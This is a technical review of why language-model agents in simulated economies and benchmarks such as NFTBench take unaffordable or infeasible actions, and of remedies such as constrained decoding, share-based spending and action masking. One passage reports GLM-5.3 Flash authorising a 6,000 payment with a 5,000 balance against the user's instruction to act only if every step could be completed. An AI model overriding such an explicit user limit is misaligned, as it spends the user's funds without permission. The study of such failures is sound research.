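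On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with a batch of 49 allocations, each moving a product from the warehouse to a machine. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units overall, but there were not enough of the requested products, and the engine rejected all 49 allocations. The agent then ended the day and waited for an order that was still on its way.

The simulation's daily report makes this mistake easy. It summarises the warehouse stock, and the agent has to look up individual products with separate queries. A large total can consist mostly of goods that nobody needs. In another Kimi K3 run, the warehouse held 2,158 units of a product that had not sold for about a month.

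However, the transcript doesn't prove that Kimi K3 relied on the total. It may instead have counted the goods in transit as already arrived. Shi and colleagues conclude that allocation plans need product-level checks, but they write that their cases "illustrate behavior without establishing prevalence or causal effects". The 49 rejections came from one plan, so they are better counted as one mistake. Long reasoning did not prevent the mistake, but the study did not compare reasoning settings, so it is unclear whether more reasoning makes such mistakes rarer.

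GLM-5.3-Flash made a smaller mistake about a single product. It requested four units in each of four allocations when the warehouse had three left. It corrected the plan at once, but made the same four requests five days later.

### Committed funds and outdated states

An agent can know what it owns and still be wrong about what it can use. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of an item on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The owner of an NFT may have rented it out, locked it or linked it to an account that holds money. The agent receives an instruction and can read the relevant records before it carries out the instruction, declares it impossible or asks the user a question. A program replays every action to grade the result. Of the 213 test tasks, 110 were feasible, 90 were infeasible and 13 required a question.

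In one task, the user wants to give an NFT to Bob but keep the 50 dollars of digital currency in its linked account. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the NFT. If it is locked, the agent should stop, because Bob would get the money too. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 45 pairs of cases like these, where the instruction is the same but one fact differs. GPT-6.1 Sol got both cases right in 42 pairs, while Mistral Small 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning each did so in only one.

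GPT-6.1 Sol handled 89 of the 90 infeasible tasks correctly, while Mistral Small 4 handled 26. The weaker models seldom claimed to have completed an infeasible task. Mistral Small 4 did so twice, but in 57 cases it asked the user a question when it should have stopped. The share of runs in which the tools refused or the blockchain reversed at least one action ranged from 0.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 21.8% for Gemma 4-31B. Lack of money was only one of many reasons these actions failed.

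Wang and colleagues also describe five failed runs, picked at random, one for each type of failure. Two of them involve commitments. In one, Claude Haiku 5.5 had to let Bob use an NFT for three days. It checked who owned the NFT but not whether someone was renting it, and it overwrote another user's active rental. The contract allowed this, so the action was feasible, but an engine that protected rentals would have rejected it. The rental was recorded separately from the ownership, much as escrow is separate from inventory in Xu and colleagues' game.

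Another user was already renting 6 of Alice's 8 units when Gemini 3.8 Flash had to rent out 5. The model correctly worked out that only 2 were free and declared the task impossible. But it had also read that the contract let Alice or her operator end the existing rental early, so it should have asked the user whether to do that.

These two runs are weak evidence that models tend to ignore committed funds. A small experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing how well models track open orders. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 logs in which operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, much as an open order takes effect only when it is matched. The model answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it happened. The difference is in the expected direction, but 17 questions are too few to be conclusive.

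In another of the five runs, an agent acted on outdated information. The user asked Claude Opus 5.5 to spend 95 dollars on an NFT with at least one usable charge. The model read that one charge was left and authorised the payment. The seller then used up the charge, as part of the test. Opus 5.5 completed the purchase without checking again and received an NFT with no charges. It later reported itself that it had not rechecked.

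Here the model's input lacked the new value, whereas in Guo and colleagues' experiments the model had it and chose an older one. Longer reasoning cannot reveal the missing value, though it can prompt the agent to look again. If agents act at the same time, even looking again may not be enough, because two buyers can both see the last unit and order it. The engine must then reject one of the orders, although neither buyer made a mistake.

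### Knowing a rule without applying it

The clearest transcript of this failure also comes from *NFTBench*. GLM-5.3 Flash read a price of 6,000 and a balance of 5,000, and the user had told it to do nothing unless it could complete every step. It authorised a payment of 6,000 anyway and submitted the purchase, which failed. It then authorised the payment again before declaring the task impossible. The model only had to compare the price with the balance, a check that a fixed program, like those that never overbid in Cattle Trade, makes every time.

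In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models break rules they have been told. They wrote 50 planning tasks in plain English, such as placing patients in hospital beds or assigning traffic to servers. Ten of the tasks had no solution. Each description lists the preconditions of every action. For example, a server can take more traffic only if its load is below its capacity. Four models attempted the tasks with six prompting methods and three agent designs, for 1,800 attempts in all. A program checked every action against a formal model of the task that the language model could not see.

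In some attempts, the model wrote a complete plan before acting. Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an infeasible action, and such plans made up 89% of the failures. In the other attempts, the model acted one step at a time and could look up the current state at any point. Infeasible actions ended 66–68% of these attempts at solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures. These shares are high partly because the first infeasible action ended the attempt, so the model could not recover.

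Although the models had the rules, they may have lacked current information about the state. When they acted step by step, they checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though the instructions advised them to check when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which they took any action, they never checked it. The infeasible actions therefore reflect failures both to apply the rules and to track the state, and the study cannot separate the two.

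In one agent design, a separate call to the same model reviewed each action before it took effect, but this made little difference. Infeasible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and could not look up the state either.

Larger models did better. Without special prompting, GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks in advance, and GPT-4o-mini solved 12.5%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its rate to 77.5%, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All four models are old, and none was trained for long reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

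### Recognising that a task is impossible

An agent that recognises when a goal is out of reach can stop before it tries to pay for it. The models in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues tested newer models by taking away tools rather than money. They had three models solve tasks from four public collections and noted which tools every successful run had used. Removing those tools left 1,036 infeasible tasks. Human checkers examined 283 of them and confirmed 94.7% as infeasible. Nine models then judged whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Some of these attempts still ended in a correct answer.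 In 91 of 100 such cases that the researchers checked, the model had answered without using any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorised the answer from public data.

Neither larger size nor reasoning consistently made models less likely to go ahead with an infeasible action. The largest Qwen3.5 model went ahead less often than the smallest (44.7% against 73.9%), but the largest Llama 3.1 model went ahead more often than the next smaller one. Switching reasoning on lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest.

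Dividing the work between two models had a larger effect. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of the infeasible tasks, but when it planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, that fell to 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the planner notices what is missing because it has to list the required capabilities first. Listing the cost of each order next to the balance might also help a buyer notice a shortfall, but their experiment did not involve money.

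In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents can predict how much of a budget they will need. They recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task, then replayed each run turn by turn. At each turn, they asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more it would use, or to declare the task impossible. In three of the tasks, the model estimated how much text it still had to generate. In the fourth, it ran an electronics business with limits on spending, time and warehouse space.

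The models' estimates were too optimistic in all 20 combinations of model and task. When a range missed the true figure, it was more often too low than too high. In the business simulation, the ranges contained the true figure between 17.3% and 50.2% of the time, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually identified the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

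Such forecasts don't measure overspending, because an agent can underestimate its future costs and still never place an order it cannot afford. But an agent that underestimates them is likely to spend too freely at first and later be unable to afford a purchase it needs.

Weaker models were more optimistic in Lin and colleagues' tests, so better models may reduce this problem. Training also helped in part. On a box-pushing puzzle, a small model's accuracy in judging whether a task was possible rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training, but the ranges it estimated still missed the true figure more than half the time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents trained to watch their remaining budget, and concludes that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

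### Rules the agent never saw

Sometimes the prompt leaves out a rule that the engine enforces. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues limited the number of calls an agent could make but did not tell the agent the limit, so it could not plan for it. With the reviewer described above, 15.0% of attempts at solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without it, because every rejected proposal used up a call.

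The most direct evidence is the inconclusive comparison by Luo and colleagues, in which rejection rates hardly changed once the prompt gave every fact the engine checked. Missing rules cannot explain every infeasible action, since the planning models broke rules that the prompt stated in full, and the Cattle Trade prompt describes the penalty for overbidding. A larger model may guess a common rule, such as a ban on spending more than it has. But an agent is unlikely to deduce an unusual rule, such as a fee of 1 token per bid, and has to learn it from the prompt or an error message.

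### How much "hallucination" explains

Most of the errors described above did not involve balances, prices or goods that were missing from the agent's input. This counts against hallucination as the main cause, although Xu and colleagues attribute the illegal actions in their game economy to it. In Guo and colleagues' test, 331 of the small model's 333 wrong answers were old values, and the other two were copies of other values in the text. Kimi K3 had seen a real total of 4,701 units, and GLM-5.3 Flash had read both the price and its balance correctly.

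The remedies that worked also suggest that invention is not the cause, because neither gave the models information they could not have worked out from the original prompt. A snapshot raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 9 to 40 out of 40, and writing out the steps raised accuracy on Hou and colleagues' sums from 31.7% to 88.0%.

Some errors do look like inventions. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), ChatGPT followed a series of steps that changed the state of several objects. As the series grew longer, the model increasingly changed states that the current step had not mentioned, which the paper calls "hallucinated updates". Hou and colleagues saw something similar in nine small models. When they asked about people whose points had never changed, 86 of the 95 single-number answers were wrong.

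Newer models can also act on a false belief. In one run of the online-shop simulation *MerchantBench* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling its empty product slots, although 83 days remained, and corrected the belief only after day 285 had passed. An agent with a similar false belief about its balance could keep placing orders it can't afford until the engine rejects one.

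## Structured action spaces and constrained output

A designer can prevent some errors by restricting what the model can write. An agent answering in free text might say that it would like some wood and could go to about 12 for it, which a programmer would have to interpret. A typed action, such as Auction_Buy with a whole number as its price, is unambiguous. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a blueprint for economic simulations, the agent picks an action type and fills in its parameters, such as direction, price and volume. The action is then checked against budget, inventory and role permissions.

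### From one action to many small steps

A typed action can stand for a long series of moves. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often choose a direction at every step, but Xu and colleagues judged language models to be good at planning and poor at such fine control. In their game economy, two search algorithms therefore carry out the action "Task". Depth-first search looks for a resource on the map, following each route to its end before backing up. A* then finds the shortest path to the resource by repeatedly extending the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. If a unit of material lies three cells east and two cells north with nothing in the way, the single action "Task" becomes five moves.

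Code also carries out Recharge, Shop and Upgrade by fixed rules. Only the two auction actions and the negotiation action call the model again, for a price or a reply. An agent can therefore overbid only in Auction_Buy. Expanding an action into steps also means it can fail partway, because another agent can take the material while the first is walking towards it.

Agents that act through well-defined tools still make calls that fail. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices in a simulated town for up to 26 weeks. About 96% of calls to economic tools succeeded, but this figure does not show how many of the failed calls failed for lack of money. One purely social tool failed 94–97% of the time, and the agents did not measurably shift away from it.

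### How constrained decoding works

The model still has to write the typed action correctly, and *constrained decoding* enforces this as it writes. The designer describes the permitted outputs in a grammar or a schema, which is a formal list of fields and their types. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program then sets the probability of any token that the grammar or schema doesn't allow next to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The model draws its next token from the result.

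Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this step as

P_C(s_t | x, s_<t) = P(s_t | x, s_<t) · 1[s_t ∈ V_C(s_<t)] / Z_t

where s_t is the next token, s_<t the output so far, x the prompt with any reasoning that came before, and V_C the set of allowed tokens. The bracketed term is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

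Suppose an agent with 9 coins has written `{"action": "Auction_Buy", "price": ` and the schema requires the price to be a whole number of at least 0. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.33 |
| " (starts a text value) | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| - (starts a negative number) | 0.05 | No | 0 |
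| about | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Here Z_t is 0.60. The constraint removes every malformed answer, but it also makes the agent more likely to bid 12, which it cannot afford. This happens because the constraint redistributes the probability of the removed tokens to the two numbers it allows, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Constrained decoding also biases the model's choices, because it checks whether the next token is allowed without considering how likely the model is to complete an allowed answer from there. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this myopia. Suppose the schema allows only the prices 8 and 10, and the model writes numbers digit by digit. Without the constraint, it would bid 8 with probability 0.50, 12 with probability 0.45 and 10 with probability 0.05. Its first digit is therefore equally likely to be 8 or 1, and the constraint permits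 both because each can begin an allowed price. After a 1, only 0 is allowed, so the agent bids 10 half the time. If the program instead discarded complete bids of 12 and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the agent would bid 10 about 9% of the time (0.05/0.55). Sampling exactly from that distribution is impractical in general, but several methods approximate it.

### What a fixed schema can guarantee

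| Property of the answer | Guaranteed by a fixed schema? |
|---|---|
| The action's name is on the list | Yes |
| All required fields are present | Yes |
| The price is a whole number from 0 to 10 | Yes |
| This agent can pay the price now | No, because its balance changes |
| Several orders together fit the budget | No, because this depends on their sum and the balance |
| The action serves the agent's purpose | No |

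To rule out overspending, a fixed schema would have to cap the price of each order at an amount the poorest agent could pay on all its orders at once, and a cap that low would keep richer agents from trading normally. A program could instead write a new schema each turn with the agent's current balance as the highest price. That is a form of action masking, and it would still not limit the total of several orders.

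The guarantees in the table also depend on the decoding framework, because frameworks support different parts of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) therefore evaluates six frameworks on which features they claim to support, which they handle in practice, and how well their outputs comply with the schema.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. The models followed the schema on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints, and all five followed it on all 14 with them. On one task, two of the unconstrained models copied prices from a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The constraint raised their score on that task from 0 to 1.

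The constraint did not help the smallest model with a task that required a web search and an email. The model made only the search, and its answer passed the schema, which required at least one call. A different model made both calls under the constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In a simulated economy, an agent could similarly submit a well-formed purchase but omit the recharge needed to pay for it.

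Some models also act when they should do nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on running language models, reports tests with requests that none of the available tools suited. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. A schema for an economic agent should therefore include an action such as "wait", because otherwise constrained output forces the agent to do something.

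### Choosing a share of wealth

A designer can also express spending as a proportion of available money, so that no valid answer overspends. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) does this in a simulation of 100 households over 240 months. Each month the model returns two numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.02. One is the household's willingness to work, which the engine uses as the probability that the household works that month. The other is the proportion of its savings and income that the household wants to spend on essential goods.

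The engine first adds the month's income after tax to savings s. If the household chooses the share p, it intends to spend p·s. At a price P, that buys p·s/P units, but the household cannot buy more than the stock G that remains when its turn comes. Its actual spending is

c = P · min(p·s/P, G) ≤ p·s ≤ s

so a household can never spend more than it has. With $10,000 in savings and a price of $125, a share of 0.30 means $3,000, or 24 units. If only 10 units are left, the household spends $1,250 and keeps the rest.

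The last inequality holds only if p is at most 1. Li and colleagues ask for that range in the prompt, but an answer of 1.2 would still make the household overspend unless code rejected or reduced it. Because of the choice of units, the limit does not depend on the state. It is 1 for every household in every month, so a fixed schema can enforce it.

The original study used GPT-3.5. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with language-model agents, repeats its design with GPT-4o-mini and then with other models. The resulting economies behaved differently depending on the model, so the share format leaves agents considerable freedom.

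A household can always afford to spend a single share of its wealth, but several shares can add up to more than it has. A household that assigns 0.6 of its wealth to food and 0.6 to housing has committed 120%. The engine can apply each share to what remains, so that the second purchase takes 0.6 of the remaining 0.4 and total spending is 84%, but then the order of purchases matters. Alternatively, the model can give each use of money, including saving, a weight, and the engine can divide each weight by the total so that the shares sum to 1. If goods are sold in whole units, the engine must also round down. Half of 9 coins is 4.5, which buys four units at a price of 1.

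### Mistakes that the format hides

An agent that chooses shares of its wealth can still be wrong about how much it has, but the error no longer appears in the engine's log. Suppose a household has $10,000, believes it has $20,000 and wants to spend $3,000. It answers 0.15, and the engine spends $1,500. If it had answered in dollars, it would have spent the $3,000 it intended. If the household wanted to spend $12,000, the engine would reject an order in dollars and record the error. With shares, the household would answer 0.60 and spend $6,000, and the engine would record no error.

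Having households choose a share to spend, rather than a dollar amount, also affects how to interpret the results. Li and colleagues tested which economic variables influenced each household's chosen share, and savings had a significant effect for all 100 households. They consider the overall pattern consistent with how people make decisions. But part of the effect may come from expressing spending as a share. A household that wants to spend a steady $3,000 must answer 0.30 when it has $10,000 and 0.10 when it has $30,000, so its share falls as its savings grow even though its spending stays the same.

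The steps of 0.02 are also coarse for wealthy households. Each step is $200 for a household with $10,000 and $20,000 for one with $1 million. Because no household can spend more than it has, the simulation cannot represent overdrafts or consumer debt. A researcher who studies those would have to allow overspending and model the consequences. One who only wants to detect misread balances could ask the model for the intended dollar amount in an extra field, which the engine records but does not act on.

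### How reliably models follow a schema

Strong models follow most schemas without enforcement. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for an answer that fit the schema. GPT-5.4 complied in 99.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 97.9% and Gemini 3 Flash in 93.9%. At 97.9%, a simulation with 2,000 decisions would contain about 42 malformed answers. Simple bids would probably produce fewer, since most of the benchmark's schemas are nested and complex.

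The content was much less accurate than the form. On ordinary text, even the best model got only 83.0% of the individual values exactly right. The scoring is strict and counts "United States" as wrong where the expected answer is "American". Singh and colleagues work for a company whose own model is among the 21, so the ranking should be read with caution. This is less of a concern for the gap between form and content, because the gap appears in every model.

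Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, comply less often. Lee and colleagues tested six of them on four output formats and found that enforcing the format raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. Enforcement did not improve accuracy, which was 57.3% without it and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% when the models answered in free text.

### Does constrained output make decisions worse?

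Researchers disagree about why structured output can lower a model's performance. The model may do worse because the prompt asks for a format, or because the decoder then blocks some of its tokens. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed one when the format was only requested.

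*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern on 200 school-level maths problems. Two of three models did better when the prompt asked for JSON, and enforcing the format caused the larger losses. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found an even larger loss from enforcement when a small model had to schedule meetings through a calendar tool.

| Test | Effect of asking for a format | Further effect of enforcing it |
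|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open-weight models | −3.9 points | −1.6 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gpt-oss-20b | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama-3.1-8B | −3.4 | −25.3 |
| Ray, Qwen2.5-1.5B on calendar calls | Not compared | −43.5 |

Ray's result is the most relevant to an agent that places orders. The model's calls followed the schema every time, with or without enforcement, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model scheduled 180. An order for 180 units instead of 30 would also pass a schema check, and it would pass a budget check if the agent had enough money.

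Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking tokens cannot do such harm when the comparison is fair. If a correct answer satisfies the constraint, its probability after masking is its original probability divided by the product of the Z_t along the way. Each Z_t is at most 1, so masking cannot lower that probability. In the bidding example above, the affordable bid's probability rose from 0.40 to 0.67. Their experimental results are consistent with this. When six models reasoned freely and a second model then put the answer into JSON, enforcing the constraint raised accuracy on a word puzzle by 1.1 to 2.7 points, though the constraint also included a useful fact, that the answer had exactly four letters.

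The proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and it concerns an exact sequence of tokens. It does not cover cases where a grammar forbids the model's usual spacing or field order, so that the model has to write the same object in a less familiar way. This could explain why Ray's model lost accuracy under a schema it was already following, though other differences between the two set-ups could also be responsible.

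The size of the schema and the room for reasoning also matter. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy when it solved maths problems in JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked the same model for a much longer object, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Its accuracy on harder problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan attributes most of this drop to answers that hit the length limit. The limit cannot fully explain the losses in other models, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing on the same problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, a net loss of 7 answers in 133. Fan concludes that a format lowers accuracy when the task already takes a model close to its capacity.

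The most damaging set-up in Fan's study required GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, writing only the arguments with no reasoning first. The model's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An engine that requires a tool call every turn may create the same conditions.

Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and apply the format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a separate call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. The same approach brought Haiku back to 82.0% in Fan's study. Ray also recommends it, but his calendar test is not evidence for it, because the delayed version reuses the answers from the unconstrained runs and so must match their score. The extra call roughly doubles the amount of text the model generates. Putting a reasoning field before the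 price in the same answer, as in the double auction described earlier, avoids that call. The reasoning has to come first because a model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the price cannot change it.

None of these studies scored trading decisions, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. A bid usually requires less reasoning than a competition problem, so a strong model may bid just as well when it has to use a short schema. A researcher could test this by running the same agents from the same starting states with and without schema enforcement, and comparing the prices and quantities they choose as well as the number of answers that parse.

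## Action masking

Unlike a fixed schema, an action mask can keep an agent from spending more than its current balance, because a program recomputes the feasible set A(s) every turn. Action masking comes from reinforcement learning, where the agent is usually a neural network that scores every action on a fixed list.

### From scores to masked probabilities

The network gives each action a score z(a), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

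P(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b))

To apply a mask, the program sets the score of every infeasible action to minus infinity (in practice, a very large negative number) and then applies softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so only the feasible actions remain:

P_mask(a | s) = exp(z(a)) · 1[a ∈ A(s)] / Σ_{b ∈ A(s)} exp(z(b))

The example agent, from Xu and colleagues' game economy, has currency but no material or experience. The scores are invented, and the example omits the other three actions.

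| Action | Score | Feasible? | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1.0 | Yes | 21% | 62% |
| Recharge | 0.5 | Yes | 13% | 38% |
| Upgrade | 2.0 | No | 57% | 0% |
| Auction_Sell | 0.2 | No | 9% | 0% |

Without the mask, the agent would attempt an infeasible action about two-thirds of the time. With it, Task is still 1.65 times as likely as Recharge. The calculation is the same as in constrained decoding, but it applies to whole actions rather than single tokens, and the set of permitted actions changes with the agent's inventory.

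### Why an agent can still learn with a mask

Many agents learn by a *policy gradient*. After each action, training changes the network's parameters to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. The method assumes that the agent's action probabilities are a smooth function of those parameters. A mask comes from outside the network, so it was not obvious that the method would still work with one.

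*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) showed that the policy gradient theorem still applies when invalid actions are masked. In any state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too, which is all the theorem requires. Training then improves the masked policy, which is the one the agent follows.

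Suppose the agent in the example chooses Task and earns a reward of 1. The update raises the score of Task in proportion to 1 − P and lowers the score of every other action in proportion to its own P.

| Action | Change without mask | Change with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Task | +0.79 | +0.38 |
| Recharge | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| Upgrade | −0.57 | 0 |
| Auction_Sell | −0.09 | 0 |

The mask keeps the scores of infeasible actions from changing. Without it, Upgrade's score drops the most, even though the agent did not try that action.

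A programmer can implement masking incorrectly by choosing actions from the masked probabilities but computing the update from the unmasked ones. When Huang and Ontañón did this on purpose, the agents still learned, but their behaviour changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map tested, agents trained this way needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents trained with a correct mask.

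### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is to leave every action available and reduce the reward when the agent picks an invalid one. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in μRTS, a small strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker harvested resources or delivered them to a base. It chose which unit should act by giving a position on the map, and usually only two units could act, so a random choice was less likely to be valid on a larger map. They tested penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and ran each setting four times.

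| Map | Chance that a random position is valid | Reward with mask | Reward with the best penalty | Reward when the mask is removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Only small penalties worked, and only on the smallest map. With a penalty of 1, agents on that map earned nothing. They stopped making invalid choices, but the penalty also seems to have discouraged them from exploring. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with penalties took 1.6% to 3.4% of the training time to find their first reward, compared with 0.05% for agents with a mask.

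In *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly*, Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) report a similar result from a simulated factory where tasks compete for limited resources. An agent with a mask reached the best schedule within 400 training episodes, while an agent with a penalty never reached it.

Neither experiment involved money, but Huang and Ontañón give the example of buying an item in the video game Dota 2, which is invalid when the player lacks the gold. Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions. In a small economy with seven actions, an agent would often find a legal one by chance, so a mild penalty might work there as it did on the 4 × 4 map.

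### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

Huang and Ontañón showed that training with a mask is sound, but did not explain why training without one goes wrong. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify one cause in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Early in a game economy, an agent has no materials, so Upgrade is infeasible in every state it visits, and each update lowers Upgrade's score in those states. Because the same parameters produce the scores for all states, the score also falls in states where the agent would have the materials. When the agent reaches such a state, it hardly ever tries Upgrade.

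Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified network, in which each score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Let a be an action that is infeasible in every state visited so far, and s* an unvisited state where it is feasible. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for n actions, then after T updates

P_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

where K_T is the total suppression from all the updates. An update adds more to K_T if the learning rate is high, if the agent still often picks the infeasible action, or if s* has much in common with the visited states. With seven actions, the probability starts at 14%. Once K_T reaches 3, it is at most 0.7%. The proof requires that the infeasible action is always worse than some feasible one and that s* shares features with the visited states. A training bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out limits the suppression but makes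 learning less efficient.

The effect also appeared in real networks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, an agent can descend to the next level only at a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it was roughly 50% or higher.

Training without an action mask mainly slowed learning. By the end of training, three network designs scored 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 in Craftax without a mask, and 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 with one. The lack of a mask most affects learning of rare but essential actions, which in an economy may be the purchases that an agent has to save up for.

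Suppression can only affect an agent whose parameters change during the simulation. Most language-model agents in simulated economies are only prompted, so their parameters stay fixed and suppression does not affect them. It might affect a language model trained on the simulation, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not test one.

### How a mask reaches a language model

A language model writes the name of its action, so a program has no short list of action scores to overwrite. The simplest substitute for masking is a menu of feasible actions. Each turn, the engine computes A(s) and prints it in the prompt, so an agent without materials would not see Upgrade.

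A state-dependent menu differs from a list that depends only on the agent's role. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, the list for a household that trades foreign currency includes buying, selling and holding. A state-dependent menu would drop "buy" whenever the household had no cash.

A model can still name an action that is not on the menu, as Gemma-4-31B did on rare occasions in *Alpha-Kitten*. A program that can read the model's token probabilities can prevent this. It gives each feasible action a one-token label, lets the model reason, and then picks among the labels in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the model gives 0.50 to A (Task), 0.20 to B (Recharge) and 0.30 to all other tokens, the program picks Task with probability 0.50/0.70, or 71%. The labels should be one token long because the probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities,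 which puts actions with long names at a disadvantage. Some commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so a program can only ask them to choose from the menu.

For bids, the engine can give the agent an upper limit instead of a list of allowed amounts, and update the limit each turn. An agent with 9 tokens gets a limit of 9, which falls to 5 once the engine moves a bid of 4 into escrow. The model may exceed a limit that appears only in the prompt, so the engine should also put the limit in the schema if the decoder supports number ranges.

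When only a few prices are allowed, the engine can list every possible order. *The AI Economist* has 44 trading actions, one for each combination of 11 prices, two resources, and buying or selling. For an agent with 5 coins, some wood and no stone, a complete mask would remove ten bids (6 to 10 coins for either resource) and all eleven offers to sell stone, leaving 23 orders.

### Masks in the prompt during training

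Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, used a written mask to train language models to play chess. The name stands for verbalized action masking. The prompt gives the position, all legal moves and a second list of allowed moves, and the model must reason and then name one allowed move. A program checks the answer. The reward is

R = μ(s, a) if a is on the list of allowed moves, and −Penalty otherwise

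where μ(s, a) is a rating between 0 and 1 from Stockfish, a strong chess program. Malformed answers receive the same penalty. As the penalty grows, this rule approaches a hard mask, because the best policy gives less and less probability to moves that are not allowed.

The list is mainly meant to make the model try more moves. The training method compares eight answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight name the same move, the model learns nothing about which move is better. This is a real risk with models that play poorly. When Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to 100,000 positions for a comparison model, their smaller model named the solution only 5.7% of the time, and their larger one 8.9%.

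VAM therefore removes the legal moves the model has already tried and prompts it again. It stops when an answer contains the move that Stockfish rates highest, or after four rounds. For example, if a position has 30 legal moves and the first eight answers name three of them but miss the best, the next prompt allows the remaining 27.

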